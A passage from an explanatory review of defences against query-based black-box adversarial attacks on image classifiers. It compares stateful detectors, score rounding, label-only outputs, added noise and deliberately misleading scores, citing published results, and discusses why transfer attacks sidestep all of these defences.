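These detectors did much worse once attackers adapted to them. In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a general method for adapting existing query attacks to stateful detectors. When *AdvQDet* (2024) repeated such tests, the adapted attacks succeeded 37% to 100% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA, another detector based on image hashes. The paper's own detector, which compares pictures using an adapted version of CLIP's image encoder, cut the success rate to 0% and detected attacks after about three queries.

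False alarms are the other weakness. Blacklight's false-alarm rate of under 0.1% comes from collections of unrelated photographs, but a security camera sends its classifier almost the same picture all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested this with sequences of 50 images. The table shows how many sequences out of 100 each detector flagged, on CIFAR-10 and then on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues chose the settings for the tuned version of Blacklight to maximise its overall accuracy.

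| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One picture with random noise added | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Blacklight in its standard form flagged nearly every camera, and the version that left cameras alone missed about half of the attacks.

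Lee and colleagues' detector avoids the choice by using the classifier's outputs as well as the pictures. It first collects similar queries, using a looser similarity test than Blacklight's, with some hidden randomness. Once it has 15, it tracks how the probability of the class assigned to the first picture changes from query to query. On camera stills, the probability should vary at random. In an attack, each query depends on the outputs from earlier ones, so the probability tends to drift. The detector raises the alarm if the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for such dependence, detects it. A camera filming a street as it gets dark might also produce drift, and it isn't clear that the test footage included anything like that.

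There is less evidence that this detector resists adapted attacks. Lee and colleagues adapted two attacks using Feng and colleagues' method and ran each on 20 images per dataset, with up to 50,000 queries. Neither got past the detector's similarity test. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than the ImageNet result, because both attacks also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where *AdvQDet*'s tests suggest that a capable attacker should succeed. On ImageNet, the same attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images. Nobody outside the team has yet reported an attack designed specifically for this detector.

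It also has trouble with very short attacks. It needs 15 similar queries before it can check the answers, and on average it identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Square Attack sometimes succeeds with its first query, before there is a series of queries to detect.

### Returning less information

An operator can also allow the queries but reduce what the attacker learns from them, most simply by rounding the scores. If two candidates give the true class probabilities of 0.8312 and 0.8297, a service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.83 for both, and the attacker can't tell which is better. Rounding doesn't reduce accuracy because the label stays the same. But it hides only small differences, so an attacker who makes larger changes between queries can still see some of the resulting score differences.

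If a service returns only the label and hides the scores, NES needs far more queries, but newer label-only attacks have removed most of that advantage. On the undefended ImageNet network that Li and colleagues used, HopSkipJump needed a median of 12,625 queries with labels alone, and NES needed 10,213 with scores. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed 957 and NES needed 1,961. The comparison is rough because the two attacks measure their perturbation budgets in different norms, but hiding the scores no longer seems to add much to the number of queries an attacker needs. It also deprives customers of scores they might use to decide which answers a person should check.

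### Adding noise

Adding random noise to the scores a service returns makes it harder for an attacker to compare candidates. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the probability of the true class, and candidate A scores 0.620 while candidate B scores 0.615, so B is better. The service adds fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score. If A's noise happens to be −0.008 and B's +0.006, the attacker sees 0.612 for A and 0.621 for B, and keeps A, the worse candidate.

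The difference between two such noises has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the attacker ranks the two candidates in the wrong order about 36% of the time. If B were better by 0.05 instead of 0.005, this would happen about once in 5,000 comparisons. Noise therefore hinders a search that advances by many small improvements but barely affects one that finds large improvements. The attacker can also repeat each query and average the answers. With the 0.005 gap, about 22 queries per candidate would reduce the error rate to 5%, so the main effect of the noise is to multiply the number of queries the attacker needs.

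Defenders often add the noise to the image, which changes the scores indirectly. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that a little noise stopped most of the eight query attacks tested, with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, considered this too optimistic, because an attacker can take larger steps. When NES attacks on CIFAR-10 probed the image with noise as large as the defender's (0.01), the defence stopped almost none of them.

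Qin and colleagues also proved a bound on how often noise reverses a comparison. If $h$ is the true difference between two candidates' scores, $\nu$ the size of the noise, $d$ the number of values in the image and $L_0$ the fastest rate at which the score can change, then

$$P(\text{reversal}) \le \frac{2 L_0\, \nu \sqrt{d}}{|h|}$$

The bound shows that what matters is the size of the noise relative to the difference it has to hide. Because the bound is an upper limit, it can't guarantee the defender any protection. It is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image and noise of 0.02, it stays above 100% unless the two candidates are more than 2.2 apart in L2 distance, and an L-infinity budget of 0.05 allows a total L2 change of only 2.8.

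Qin and colleagues attacked each network with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and gave the attacker the best settings they could find, including how often to repeat a query. The defence added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on ordinary networks and 0.05 on adversarially trained ones, which tolerate it better.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | NES fails | Square Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
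| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.6% | 1% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, with noise | 93.6% | 5% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 89.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, with noise | 87.4% | 84.2% | 73.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary, with noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.6% | 72.4% | 15.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, with noise | 58.2% | 86.4% | 38.6% |

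On an ordinary network, noise lowers accuracy by two or three points, and Square Attack still succeeds about nine times out of ten. Noise helps more when combined with adversarial training, where it raised Square Attack's failure rate by about 23 points on both datasets and lowered accuracy by another two to three points.

### Scores that mislead on purpose

A service can also deliberately alter its scores while keeping the label correct. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a 2022 defence, changes the margin between the top score and the runner-up so that some changes to the image that bring the attacker closer to success appear to do the opposite. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reports that the 2022 defence kept 61.7% accuracy against a standard attack, but only 41.5% once the attack took the defence into account.

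Fu and colleagues' replacement divides the range of possible margins into intervals, and cuts each interval into narrow strips that alternate between two formulas. With their illustrative settings, true margins of 6.0, 5.2 and 4.4 become reported margins of 6.6, 0.84 and 5.48, so the attacker's steady progress looks like a large gain followed by a large setback. Reversing the direction of the search doesn't help because the pattern keeps switching. They report that this defence beats the earlier ones on ImageNet even when the attacker adapts to it.

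Honest customers also see the altered margins. If 5.2 is a gap between raw scores, the classifier assigns its answer about 180 times the probability of the next one, but a reported gap of 0.84 implies a ratio of only 2.3. Fu and colleagues point out that the defence also does nothing against label-only attacks, because it never changes a label.

### One image per attack

All of these defences act on the exchange between the attacker and the service, but an attacker with a generator trained on a surrogate model needs very little exchange. Zheng and colleagues describe transfer attacks as working offline. After training, the attacker runs each photograph through the generator and sends the service one altered picture. The detector has no earlier version to compare it with, and noise in the scores can't mislead the attacker about which of several candidates is best, because there is only one.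 Hiding the scores doesn't help either, because the attacker doesn't use them. Even if the attacker adds the same universal perturbation to a thousand different photographs, their fingerprints should be unrelated, since Blacklight's coarse scale removes most of the perturbation and keeps the photographs.

Some attackers first copy the target by querying it, as in the black-box version of AdvGAN. A detector may catch them if they send many altered versions of the same pictures. Adding noise to the input might also spoil some fragile perturbations, but Qin and colleagues did not test transfer attacks.

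Chen and colleagues recognised the gap and combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 this cut the success rate of transferred FGSM images from 73.8% to 14.4%, about the same as the network's error rate on unaltered pictures, which had risen from 7.8% to 14.6%. The combination is also weaker than it looks, because FGSM is an easy test. On most pictures, Naseer and colleagues' generators fooled ImageNet networks that had this kind of training.

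Chen and colleagues mention an even simpler way to evade any query detector. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker who doesn't care which picture is misclassified can expect to find a mistake after submitting about 13 ordinary, unrelated photographs.
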